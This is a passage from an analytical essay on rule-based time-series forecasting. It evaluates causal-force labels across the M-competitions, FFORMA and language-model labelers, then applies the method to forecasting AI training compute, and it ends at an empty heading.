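With the new damping, the forecast rises over six years by less than half as much as it does with the growth label. It also turns down in the last year, although the series has risen steadily and every component method projects a further rise. The downturn occurs because the blend shifts weight from the high short-range forecast to the flattened long-range one, which lowers the blend by more than the rise in the two forecasts lifts it. The team may have handled this in the code, but the change they describe to rule 89 would not prevent it.

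The tuning still made sense for M3. If a forecaster knows nothing about a series, its trend may be about to end, and projecting all of it is risky. The best free-standing method in the competition, the Theta method entered by Vassilis Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos, was also cautious. On annual data it amounts to simple exponential smoothing plus half the slope of the fitted line. For the invented product with sales of 128,000 and a slope of 6,400 a year, it would add 3,200 a year. Theta halves the trend for every series, whereas the rule base cuts it by half or more only over several years, and only if the label is missing.

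### Quarterly and monthly data

A rate of 40% per period would flatten a monthly forecast almost at once. The team set rule 89 at 10% for quarterly series and at 3% for monthly series and those at other intervals. The three rates look very different, but they amount to similar damping per calendar year:

| Data | Damping per period | Damping per year | Share of the trend left in the last forecast period |
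|---|---|---|---|
| Annual (6 years ahead) | 40% | 40% | 8% |
| Quarterly (8 quarters ahead) | 10% | 34% | 48% |
| Monthly (18 months ahead) | 3% | 31% | 60% |

For monthly data, the team damped the trend less than the original rule would have, since 5% a month removes 46% of the trend in a year. The annual rate stands out mainly because the forecasts run for six years, long enough for the trend to disappear.

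The team took logarithms of these series, removed the trend and estimated the seasonal pattern with moving averages. They then applied the rules to the seasonally adjusted data, and the program put the seasonal pattern back into the forecast. Hibon had given all entrants seasonal factors for the series that passed a statistical test for seasonality. The team tried these factors but found no overall improvement, so they kept their own.

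Even with the lighter damping, Holt's method beat the rule base on short-period data for the first one to five periods ahead. When the team sorted the series by their features, they found that Holt's was better on smooth series without jumps, while the rule base beat Holt's, the random walk and equal weights where the basic and recent trends disagreed. They therefore added a rule for short-period data. If a series has no discontinuities, varies little around its trend (a coefficient of variation below 0.2) and has short and long trends that agree, all the initial trend weight goes to Holt's method. Otherwise the original starting weights apply.

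This new rule shows what the rule base can do without subject knowledge. All three conditions come from the data, and the team found them by looking at where the forecasts failed. The rule also shows how little of the 1992 system carried over to monthly data, since the best starting point for the series that are easiest to forecast was a single method that the rule base had been designed to improve on.

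### How the entry did

Armstrong and colleagues report that the rule base was substantially more accurate on the annual series than both the random walk and equal-weights combining. It did not improve on combining for shorter-period data, which they thought might be due to poor calibration. Adya and colleagues add that the rule base's advantage on annual data was greatest at long horizons.

Neither account gives error figures or ranks for the M3 series. Both compare the entry with two weak rivals and leave out the strong ones, so "substantially more accurate" is hard to weigh. The competition's main score was the sMAPE (symmetric mean absolute percentage error), which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. Hyndman, the statistician who wrote R's *forecast* software, lists the overall scores of the leading entries. He also recalculated them, with slightly different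 results, and added automatic methods from his own free package. The MASE in the last column compares each error with the average error of a simple no-change forecast on the past data.

| Method | sMAPE, published | sMAPE, recalculated | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 13.01 | 12.76 | 1.39 |
| ForecastPro (commercial) | 13.19 | 13.06 | 1.47 |
| ForecastX (commercial) | 13.49 | 13.09 | 1.42 |
| Automatic Box-Jenkins | 14.01 | 13.72 | 1.54 |
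| Hyndman's exponential smoothing | | 13.07 | 1.43 |
| Hyndman's ARIMA | | 13.57 | 1.45 |
| Average of Hyndman's two methods | | 12.77 | 1.40 |

The top scores are close. Theta's published score is about 4% lower than ForecastX's, and a plain average of two automatic methods matches Theta almost exactly. The statistics software company EViews (2015) reran the competition with its own package and found that averaging models could beat the best single model.

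*The M3 Competition* (Koning, Franses, Hibon and Stekler, 2005) tested the results for statistical significance. Some methods were significantly better than others, but the claim that a combination beats the methods it combines "was not proven". The paper also confirmed that complexity and accuracy were unrelated, which is a reason to require a clear margin over simple methods from a system of 64 rules.

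*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, by Hyndman and Koehler, recommends against all the measures used in M3, including the sMAPE. One problem with the sMAPE is that it penalizes a low forecast more than a high forecast that misses by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 150 gets an sMAPE of 50/125, or 40%, while a forecast of 50 gets 50/75, or 67%. This matters for this entry because a rule base that damps every annual trend by 40% will often forecast too low on growing series, and the sMAPE would penalize those errors more heavily than an ordinary percentage error would.

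### What the entry tested

In the 1992 data, the rule base did no better than equal weights on the 22 M-competition series with unknown causal forces. The M3 annual series were a far larger sample that also lacked causal labels, and there the rules helped, although the team had first retuned them for the purpose.

A separate analysis supports the same conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues treated the causal forces of all 126 M-competition series as unknown and sorted the series by whether their basic and recent trends agreed. Over six years, Holt's method had a cumulative error 40% lower than the random walk's on the 109 series where the trends agreed, but only 8% lower on the 17 where they did not. The data alone can therefore help a forecaster judge how far to trust a trend, though 17 series is a small sample.

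The M3 results don't measure the value of the labels, because the team ran the method only without them. Measuring it would have required runs with and without labels on the same series, as in 1993. The good annual result is consistent with labels cutting the error by another tenth or adding nothing to a well-tuned rule base.

The M3 result adds to the doubt about the 1993 estimate, which came from rules tuned with the labels in place. The M3 team found that the settings for unknown forces were far from optimal, at least for the M3 data. A rule base tuned to work without labels might have narrowed the 12% gap at six years. It might also have widened it, because the M-competition series mostly had strong upward trends, which 40% damping would have understated. Nobody has run that comparison. The M3 team did not report trying a blanket "growth" label, which the 1993 paper had also left untested.

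### Learning the weights from 100,000 series

The developers of the rule base had tuned its weights by hand on 90 series. With many more series, a program can learn the weights directly. Pablo Montero-Manso, George Athanasopoulos, Rob Hyndman and Thiyanga Talagala did this in FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging), their entry in the 2018 M4 competition, which had 100,000 series.

FFORMA holds back the last stretch of each series, fits nine standard methods to the rest, and records each method's error on the part held back. The methods include the random walk, Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. It also calculates 42 features of each series. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, then learns to turn the features into nine weights that sum to 1. Training minimizes the weighted average of the methods' errors. For the real forecast, FFORMA calculates the features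 of the full history, uses them to get the weights, and combines the nine forecasts.

The features are numerical measures such as the strength and curvature of the trend and the entropy of the series, which is high when the series is hard to predict. Slides that Talagala published as thiyangt demonstrate a related tool that calculates such features for the 181 annual series of the M-competition, trains on them, and is then applied to M3 series. Several features correspond to conditions in the 1992 rules. Rule 45 moves 20 points to the random walk if the analyst sees an unstable recent trend, whereas FFORMA varies the size of the shift according to all the measured features of the series.

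M4 ranked point forecasts by the overall weighted average (OWA), which is the average of a method's sMAPE and MASE after each is divided by the same measure for a seasonally adjusted random walk. Lower is better, and 1 means no improvement on the random walk.

| Method in M4 | Place | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network | 1 | 0.821 |
| FFORMA | 2 | 0.838 |
| Median of four standard methods | 6 | 0.848 |
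| Theta | Benchmark | 0.897 |
| Average of three exponential smoothing methods | Benchmark | 0.898 |
| Damped trend | Benchmark | 0.907 |

FFORMA came second, with a score 2% worse than that of the winning method, built by Slawek Smyl of Uber. It beat the organizers' simple average by about 7%. But Fotios Petropoulos and Ivan Svetunkov took the median of four good automatic methods, using no features or learned weights, and FFORMA beat that by only about 1%. Most of FFORMA's lead over the benchmarks probably came from better component methods, with the feature-based weights adding a little more. Even with 100,000 series to learn from, knowing the statistical features of a series gave only a modest gain over treating all series alike. A few dozen hand-set rules would be unlikely to get much more from the same information.

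The damped trend, later a benchmark in M4, was hard to beat in the NN3 competition, which tested neural networks and other machine-learning methods with M3's accuracy measures. *Advances in forecasting with neural networks* reports that only one neural network beat it on the sMAPE. The M3 team had listed adding the damped trend and bringing back Brown's method as possible ways to strengthen the rule base's short-period forecasts.

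FFORMA's features do not include the causal force. The method would be well suited to testing the labels, because a researcher could add the label as a feature and see whether the error falls. But the test would require thousands of labeled series, which the later M competitions did not supply.

### What entrants knew in M4, M5 and M6

The M4 organizers removed anything that might identify the original series, including starting dates. Entrants knew only each series' broad field, such as finance or demography, and how often it was measured. A forecaster could perhaps have guessed "growth" for most demographic series, but had no grounds for judging any particular one.

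M5, in 2020, gave entrants more information. They forecast daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores and received prices, a calendar of events and each product's department. The product codes did not identify the items, so a forecaster could not tell a new snack from one in decline. The forecasts also ran only 28 days ahead. The causal forces Armstrong and Collopy had in mind work over years, and within four weeks a planned price cut is more useful to a forecaster than a growth label.

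Entrants in M6, which ran for a year from early 2022, knew which assets they were forecasting (the shares of 50 large American companies and 50 exchange-traded funds) and could have used any public information about them. But the task was to estimate how each asset's return over the next four weeks would rank among the 100. Believing that growth forces act on a company's sales helps little with this, because other investors believe the same and the share price already reflects it. Exchange rates, the usual example for the "unknown" label, pose the same difficulty.

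### Pretrained models

Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, both released in 2024, extend learning from many series. Each is a large neural network trained on a huge collection of series, and it can forecast a new series without being fitted to it. By 2025, models of this kind led GIFT-Eval, Salesforce's public benchmark covering many fields and frequencies.

When a user supplies only past values, such a model has the same information as the rule base had in M3. If a growing product has a bad year and a dying product has the same sales history, the model gives both the same forecast. Some newer versions also accept related series, such as planned prices, which helps when a forecaster has numbers for the causes. A causal-force label is meant for cases without such numbers.

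The M3 and M4 data are a doubtful test for pretrained models because both collections, including the once-hidden values, have been public for years and may have been in the training data. Methods fitted to one series at a time do not have this problem, and researchers still use the old data to compare them. Moudiki (2025), for example, extended Theta with more flexible regression models and tested the result against standard methods on the 1,001 series of the M-competition, the 3,003 of M3 and the 23,000 annual series of M4.

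## Who assigns the labels

The M3 team knew too little about its series to label any of them. Collopy and Armstrong chose every label for the M-competition series themselves, so the gains from labels in their 1993 paper depend on their judgment. Other forecasters can expect similar gains only if they would choose similar labels and if Collopy and Armstrong's choices were not influenced by knowing how the series turned out.

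### Two coders and 36 series

For the last of their three validation tests, Collopy and Armstrong each coded the 36 series independently. They agreed 89% of the time, averaged over all the features. Agreement was lower on some of the most important features, at 81% for the causal force, 81% for whether the basic trend had changed, and 75% for functional form. They wrote that better reliability would be desirable for these three.

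The two coders chose the same causal force for 29 of the 36 series, or 81%. Armstrong and colleagues later called this agreement acceptable and better than chance, because there were five possible categories. Two coders picking among five labels at random would agree 20% of the time.

That comparison is too generous, because some labels were much more common than others. Of the 126 series, 68% were labeled "growth" and about 17% "unknown". Two coders assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about half the time, including 46% of the time (0.68 × 0.68) on "growth" alone. Agreement of 81% is therefore about three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6. The sample is also small, and with 29 matches out of 36, the long-run rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere between 65% and 90%.

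The two authors were also unusually likely to agree, because they had designed the features together and had already worked through the other 90 series by the last test.

The percentage gives every disagreement equal weight, although some change the forecast much more than others. On the simplified series that rises by 10 units a year, choosing "unknown" instead of "growth" lowers the six-year forecast by 10 units, and choosing "decay" lowers it by 19.

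Collopy and Armstrong had only general knowledge of the subjects and lacked a dependable label for 37% of the series, counting the 22 unknown and 25 unclear ones. Because of this, Armstrong and colleagues believed that the studies had underestimated rule-based forecasting, since forecasters in a company would know far more about their own series.

A product manager may assign better labels than an outsider, because the manager may know that the company plans to withdraw a product next year, which nobody could learn from a title such as "Company Data". But if the manager's budget depends on the forecast, the manager has a reason to label the product as growing. The 1992 and 1993 tests used no labels from insiders, so they provide no evidence on whether the extra knowledge outweighs the bias.

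This problem is more acute for auditors, who often forecast a client's account balances to check whether the reported figures are believable. In *The Reduced Rules Rule Based Forecasting Decision Support System*, Bern and Lusk (2020) describe software that applies a shortened rule base to this work, where the original was little used. The client's managers know best which forces act on sales, but they also prepared the figures under audit. If an auditor accepts their growth label, the forecast will be higher and an overstated sales figure will look less suspicious.

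The handbook chapter advises forecasters to ask more than one expert, especially when the label is in doubt. If three experts judge independently and each have an 80% chance of choosing the right label, at least two will be right about 90% of the time. Voting helps less when the experts share an employer or training, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

### What a program can detect

Hand coding is slow, and Adya and colleagues called the reliability of the ratings modest. Their program coded six of the ten features that people had judged by hand, including changes in the basic trend, unusual last observations and functional form. It used simple statistics, such as the slope of a fitted line and first differences (the changes from one observation to the next).

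The invented product has sales of 100, 104, 108, 112 and 128, so its first differences are 4, 4, 4 and 16. From these differences, a program can easily pick out the last year as unusual, but it cannot find the reason.

On the 122 series that the program coded, accuracy improved as often as it declined. That count ignores the size of each change, but Adya and colleagues also found little or no decline on several error measures. Armstrong and colleagues report consistent results on a further 458 series.

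The program and the human coders disagreed most about functional form, which was also the feature on which Collopy and Armstrong had agreed least with each other. The disagreement therefore does not mean the program was wrong.

The program also flagged more series than the people did. The extra flags make the forecasts more cautious, because signs of instability shift weight to the random walk.

People continued to code the causal force, along with three other features that depend on knowledge of the subject. Coding all four took less than a minute per series, so automating the work would have saved little time. A deeper obstacle is that a program given only the numbers would have to infer the label from the trend, so it would label every rising series "growth" and every falling one "decay". No series would then be contrary, and the rule against extrapolating contrary trends would never apply.

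A useful label has to come from outside the series. If the program instead took the label from the basic trend and checked the recent trend against it, the label would add nothing, because the rule base already compares those two trends.

### Students with 65 rules and with 12

Researchers have tested whether people without forecasting expertise can apply the rules once the features are coded. Lusk and two colleagues gave non-experts a minimal scheme that improved a little on forecasts drawn by eye but was far less accurate than the larger rule base. They concluded that they had probably removed too many rules.

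Adya and Lusk tested their 12 rules in 2009 on 24 graduate students in a forecasting course at Otto von Guericke University in Germany. Each student forecast three M-competition series with the 12 rules and three others with the 65 rules that remain when Brown's method is dropped. Half of the students started with the short list and half with the long one. They worked in a computer lab for up to six hours on each of two days and could win small cash prizes for accuracy. Two students skipped one series in each set, which left 840 forecasts.

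The paper compares these results with forecasts the students made on the first day of the course, before any teaching, with forecasts from a program that applies the 65 rules automatically, and with the original 1992 forecasts.

| Forecasts | Number | MdAPE | Median error relative to the random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students before the course | 426 | 14.1% | 1.08 |
| Students with 65 rules | 420 | 11.9% | 0.84 |
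| Students with 12 rules | 420 | 11.7% | 0.88 |
| Program with 65 rules | 72 | 6.4% | 0.79 |
| Original 1992 forecasts | | 8.7% | 0.55 |

Before the course, the students typically drew a line by hand and read the forecast off it. In more than half of the cases, repeating the last observation would have been more accurate. With either list of rules, their median error was about 16% lower than on the first day.

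The rules cannot account for all of that improvement. Between the two tests, the students took a forecasting course. They also had only 45 minutes for their first three forecasts but most of a day for the later ones, and they could win prizes. A second group that took the same course without learning the rules would have separated the effect of the rules from that of the teaching.

The comparison between the two lists is cleaner, because each student used both and the order made no detectable difference. The short list was as accurate as the long one and much quicker to use. Most students finished with it in the morning, whereas everyone who used the 65 rules also needed the afternoon. But the 840 forecasts covered only about 15 different series, so they overlap heavily, and the study could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

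The program's figures are harder to interpret. It had the lowest percentage error but did much worse than the original forecasts when both were measured against the random walk. It covered only 12 of the series, so part of the difference may come from which series were missing.

The starting weights may also partly explain why the students' forecasts were less accurate than the original ones. The paper gives the random walk 40% of the weight in the short-range trend at the start, whereas the 1992 rules gave it none. On a steadily rising series, this removes 40% of the short-range trend before any rule applies, and most M-competition series were rising.

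Four of the 12 rules use the causal force. Two apply when it is unknown, and two shift weight to the random walk when both trends conflict with it. The students apparently chose the labels themselves, since many of their questions were about the definitions of the features. About nine students worked on each series, enough to measure how often novices choose the same label, but Adya and Lusk scored only the forecasts.

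### Language models as a source of domain knowledge

A language model can read a series' title and description, and has learned a great deal of general knowledge from its training text. It could therefore supply the outside information that a program working only with numbers lacks, at little cost per series.

*Context is Key* (2024) tests whether models can use such information in a forecast. Its benchmark pairs numerical series with text written for each task, and every task requires understanding that text. Giving a language model the numbers and text together in a simple prompt produced more accurate forecasts than all the other methods tested, including statistical models and pretrained time-series models.

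This result is less surprising than it sounds because every task depends on the text, which puts a method that reads only numbers at a large disadvantage. The result shows that language models can use text that determines the answer, such as a notice that a shop will be closed next week. Someone who assigns a causal force usually has much less information. The series title may be "Sales of portable radios", and the judgment that sales face decay has to come from knowing what happened to portable radios.

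A language model asked to label General Motors' sales as of 1970 was probably trained on text about the company's later history. It may choose the right label because of that text. Researchers call this leakage, and it would make the model's score a poor measure of how well it labels series whose future is unknown.

*Nexus* (2026) describes a forecasting system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of its three benchmarks, LEAF, combines series such as temperature and electricity with detailed records of events. All of LEAF's data come from after September 2025, to prevent the outcomes from leaking into the model's training data. This works only if the training data end before the forecast period begins, which needs checking for a model released in 2026.

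The second benchmark, GIFT-CTX, pairs series with descriptions of shocks and of lasting changes in a series' behavior. A date limit may not be enough here, because a description can contain part of the answer. This happens if someone wrote "demand collapsed after the recall" once the collapse was visible, but not with a recall notice dated on the day of the announcement. The third benchmark, GIFT-Eval, has no text, so it tests how well the system forecasts from numbers alone.

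*Context is Key* and *Nexus* both score the forecast itself. A good score could come from a sound judgment about causes, but also from copying a number in the text or recognizing a pattern in the series. Testing a model as a labeler would take a different experiment:

1. Give the model each series' title, description and cutoff date, and have it choose one of the six labels.
2. Run the rule base with those labels, with every series marked "unknown", and with every series marked "growth".
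3. Compare the errors on observations from after the model's training data end.

The test should include a baseline that labels every series "growth", because it would match Collopy and Armstrong's labels on 68% of the M-competition series without using any information about the series.

Several models could also label the same series, giving an agreement rate like the one from 1992. High agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy, since the models learned from much the same text. Collopy and Armstrong had the same problem on a smaller scale because they developed the method together.

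### Hindsight

Collopy and Armstrong also knew something about the future of the series they coded. They judged the 1970 General Motors figure before looking at the held-back years, but they were developing the rules in the late 1980s, when anyone who followed American business knew that the company had not kept shrinking. The vague titles that limited their knowledge, such as "Company Data", gave some protection against this hindsight, because they could not recall what happened to a series they could not identify.

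A little hindsight can make worthless labels look good. Suppose ten products each sell 100 units, and sales of each have been falling by 5 units a year. Six years later, five are back at 100 and five have fallen to 70. Holt's method forecasts 70 for all ten.

A coder in the first year cannot tell the products apart and labels them all "growth". This makes all ten series contrary, so the rule against extrapolating contrary trends gives a forecast of 100 for each. That forecast is off by 30 units for five products, and Holt's method is off by 30 units for the other five. Both have an average error of 15 units, so the labels have not improved accuracy.

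Another coder labels the products ten years later, remembers that two of them kept declining, and labels those two "decay" and the other eight "growth". This leaves eight contrary series. On these, the flat forecast misses three products, with an average error of 11.25, and Holt's method misses five, with an average error of 18.75. The rule now appears to cut the error by 40% because the coder remembered two outcomes.

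For the M-competition series, the 1993 paper reported a six-year gain of the same size, in median errors, on 20 contrary series. Such a small sample does not show that hindsight produced the gain, but a few labels influenced by memory would be enough to affect it, and the coders might not notice the influence.

The right label can seem natural afterward, as with Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich's bet on metal prices. Armstrong and colleagues chose "decay" for these prices. They acknowledged that resource exhaustion might push prices up, but judged that human ingenuity seldom lets this have a strong effect. Simon and Ehrlich would have disagreed about the label in 1980, and under Collopy and Armstrong's own instructions a force that is not obvious should stay "unknown".

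Forecasters can prevent this by writing the labels down before the outcome exists. A useful record includes the label, the reason for it, the date and the last observation the coder had seen. It can also include an event that would change the label, such as the withdrawal of marketing support. When new data arrive, the forecaster scores each forecast with the label in force when it was made. If a product's label changes from growth to decay in year three, the forecasts from years one and two keep the growth label. Otherwise the later correction would improve the scores of forecasts that were wrong.

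The drawback is that, with annual data and a six-year horizon, a test started today would take six years to produce its first complete results. Hiding the names and dates of old series would be faster, and the M4 organizers did something similar, but it would also remove the knowledge needed to assign a label.

Older language models offer a possible shortcut because their training data exclude the last three years, which a person cannot forget. A researcher could take a model whose training data end in 2023, have it label series as of that year, and immediately score the forecasts against observations from 2024 onward. The model must have no web access, and the researcher must be sure that later training did not add newer facts. The labels would then be as good as dated ones, but the test could cover only the years after the model's training data end.

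## AI training compute

No published study appears to have applied causal-force labels to AI data. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, sorts 72 articles by method. Of these, 28 use growth curves, 19 use machine learning, 18 use time-series models such as exponential smoothing, and 7 use other methods. The review has no category for rule-based forecasting. People who forecast AI often start from a constant growth rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, treats constant growth in research compute as a "stylized fact."

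Labeling AI series illustrates the method but cannot show that the labels improve forecasts, because the outcomes are years away. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It has grown steeply for years, with strong forces pushing it both upward and downward.

### The data and their gaps

Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. Over five years, 4× annual growth compounds to about 1,000× and 6× to about 7,800×, so uncertainty in the growth rate alone makes a five-year forecast uncertain by a factor of nearly eight. The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

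The hardware has grown more slowly. The table adds figures from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* and from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), with doubling times converted to yearly growth.

| Series | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest language-model training runs | 5× | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the largest data center | 3.3× | Epoch AI |
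| Total installed AI computing power, since 2022 | 3.3× | Emberson |
| Performance of the leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of the largest data center | 2.3× | Epoch AI |

Estimates for recent models are scarce because most developers do not publish the compute they use. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed models released after early 2025. Some older estimates are also weak. For example, Epoch AI inferred its figure of 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores.

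*My picture of the present in AI* gives one informal estimate for 2026, 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. It assumes 300 megawatts of chips that together perform 4×10²⁰ operations a second, running for three months at 40% utilization. The estimate is 2.6 times the Grok 4 figure, an increase that the trend of 5× a year would produce in about seven months. It is too rough to show whether growth has slowed.

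The series also covers only the final training run, although developers use compute for experiments too. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of the spending that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed.

### Functional form and GPT-5

Training compute clearly grows multiplicatively. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) justifies this choice by noting that exponential growth arises when growth is proportional to the current value. The choice between an additive and a multiplicative trend matters more here than any causal-force label. If compute rose from 0.2 to 1 over the past year, adding 0.8 a year gives 5 after five years, while multiplying by 5 each year gives 3,125.

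OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, may be an unusual observation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes it as the first GPT model that probably used less training compute than its predecessor. Each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

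The drop came from a change in technique. Most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text, as for the post-training that follows. From September 2024, new post-training methods for reasoning models made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and scaling up these methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than it could spare.

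If a forecaster flags GPT-5 as unusual, rule 4 of the 1992 rule base would average the last observation with its forecast. Suppose GPT-5 used 10²⁶ FLOP (an invented figure) and the forecast was 10²⁷ FLOP. The rules use logarithms for a multiplicative series, so the adjusted value is about 3×10²⁶ FLOP.

Whether to flag GPT-5 depends on whether the change was temporary. The 1970 General Motors strike was clearly temporary, but a training method that used less compute might have lowered the trend permanently. Epoch AI expected compute to return to the trend because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large share of the budget.

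Later evidence suggests the same. In November 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of its models, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved markedly from GPT-5.3 on. But better data and algorithms also improve perplexity, so the improvement does not prove that training runs grew.

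The problem largely disappears if the series contains only the largest training runs, whoever did them, because Grok 4 then sets the latest peak. A series of the best-performing models would be much flatter. Epoch AI notes that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. A forecaster who wants to predict capabilities might prefer the flatter series.

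### Forces for and against growth

Investment pushes compute up. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing 4× a year.

Competition mostly pushes training compute up too. OpenAI and Anthropic have been signing contracts for more capacity, and tight supply raised the hourly price of AI chips by about 30% in 2026. But competition also left OpenAI short of time, which helps explain why GPT-5 used less compute.

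Several forces work against growth:

- **Power:** Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and the power capacity of the largest site has grown less than half as fast as training compute.
- **Chip supply:** The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.
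- **Cost:** The cost of training has risen by 3.5× a year. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, so five more years at that rate would bring a single run to about $260 billion.
- **Lead times:** Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the model. Investors therefore wait longer to find out whether the last expansion paid off.
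- **Limits on training:** OpenAI published its perplexity figures partly as a basis for "future pacing efforts", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped that the field could agree on common limits. This is still a proposal.

A short pause in training would hardly affect a five-year forecast of training compute. If compute grows 5× a year, losing one month of growth lowers the final figure by about 13%, and losing a full year lowers it by 80%.

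These constraints slow growth, but apart from a strict limit or a collapse in funding, none of them would make the largest run smaller than Grok 4's. The label is therefore "growth", whether compute keeps rising by 5× a year or slows to 1.5×. Few people would dispute the direction, but there is disagreement about the rate, which a causal-force label does not provide.

### Five years under four settings

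The rule base nevertheless uses the label to decide how much of the past rate to keep. For a multiplicative series, it damps the yearly step in the logarithm. With a damping factor D, a trend of 5× a year grows over five years by

5^(1 + (1 − D) + (1 − D)² + (1 − D)³ + (1 − D)⁴)

The exponent is 5 with no damping, 4.52 with 5% damping, and 2.31 with 40% damping, which the M3 team used for annual series with unknown forces. The last column of the table starts from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025.

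| Setting | Growth in year 3 | Growth in year 5 | Five-year total | Largest run in mid-2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, no damping | 5× | 5× | 3,125× | 1.6×10³⁰ |
| Unknown, 1992 rule (5%) | 4.3× | 3.7× | about 1,450× | 7×10²⁹ |
| Unknown, M3 rule (40%) | 1.8× | 1.2× | about 41× | 2×10²⁸ |
| Random walk | 1× | 1× | 1× | 5×10²⁶ |

Under Armstrong and Collopy's rule for contrary trends, a forecaster would use a random walk only if they labeled training compute "decay" or "opposing". The informal 2026 estimates probably already exceed the random-walk forecast.

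Changing the causal-force label from growth to unknown halves the five-year total under the 1992 rule. This is a smaller difference than that between growth of 4× and 6× a year, so a better estimate of the past rate would be more useful than the label. Under the M3 rule, the same change divides the total by 76. The M3 team tuned the rule's 40% setting on ordinary annual series, most of which grow far more slowly than this one, so there is little reason to think it suits this series.

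These totals use the long-range trend alone, without blending in the undamped short-range model, which still has a third of the weight in year five. With the assumptions from the M3 example, blending raises the 41× total to about 120×.

### Splitting compute into its parts

Decomposition by causal forces offers a way to use more detailed knowledge. Training compute is a product of three parts:

training compute = number of chips × performance per chip × training time

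Epoch AI fitted a trend to each part of training compute, using the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew by 1.69× a year (the 10th to 90th percentile range is 1.50× to 1.91×), performance per chip by 1.41× (1.36× to 1.48×) and training time by 1.53× (1.37× to 1.71×). These rates multiply to 3.65×, below the measured 4.17× for total compute, because Epoch lacks data on some parts for some models. For models with data on all three, the product grew by 4.27× a year. A fourth part, the share of the chips' top speed that a run achieves, may add about 1.1× a year, but Epoch has estimates for only 22 models.

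Performance per chip gets the growth label with little doubt, but the gains come in spurts. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Training time has a practical limit, because a developer who starts a run today commits to today's chips and algorithms, while a competitor who waits can use better ones. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware price-performance 1.35× a year, or about 4× combined. In a simple model, a run that lasts L years and must finish by a fixed date has useful compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), where g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.4. This is highest at L = 1/g, or 0.71 years, which matches Epoch's median limit of 8.6 months.

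Run lengths for the leading models have grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and Epoch expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. They could therefore increase by about 1.85× from mid-2025. None of the six labels fits a series that rises to a limit and stays there. "Regressing" comes closest, since the limit is a known value, but a forecaster would do better to project the trend up to the limit and then switch to a random walk.

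| Part | Growth per year | Treatment | Five years, trend continued | Five years, with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | Growth | 13.8× | 13.8× |
| Performance per chip | 1.41× | Growth | 5.6× | 5.6× |
| Training time | 1.53× | Growth to a ceiling | 8.4× | 1.85× |
| Training compute | 3.65× | | about 640× | about 140× |

The ceiling accounts for the whole drop from 640× to 140×. The direct forecast of 3,125× is not fairly comparable with either number because it uses a faster rate from a later period.

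The number of chips is still hard to label, because investment pushes it up while power, chip supply and lead times hold it back. Splitting compute into parts has therefore left most of the original conflict in this one. If a forecaster labels it "unknown", the forecast for compute falls to about 110× with 5% damping and about 35× with 40%.

The split also fails a condition that Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum set in 2005, which requires the forces to imply trends in different directions. All three parts have been rising. The gain comes from knowing that one of them has a limit, which a forecaster could learn without causal-force labels.

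The forecast depends heavily on how fast the hardware grows. Multiplying the chip and performance rates gives about 2.4× a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives the same figure for training hardware. The record for the largest data center has risen faster, by 3.3× a year, which would raise the forecast to about 700×.

Construction plans suggest that training compute will grow more slowly than it has recently. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which is growth of about 2.2× a year. Training compute could grow faster, since somebody could still announce a larger site and developers can spread one run over several data centers.

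### Published projections for 2030

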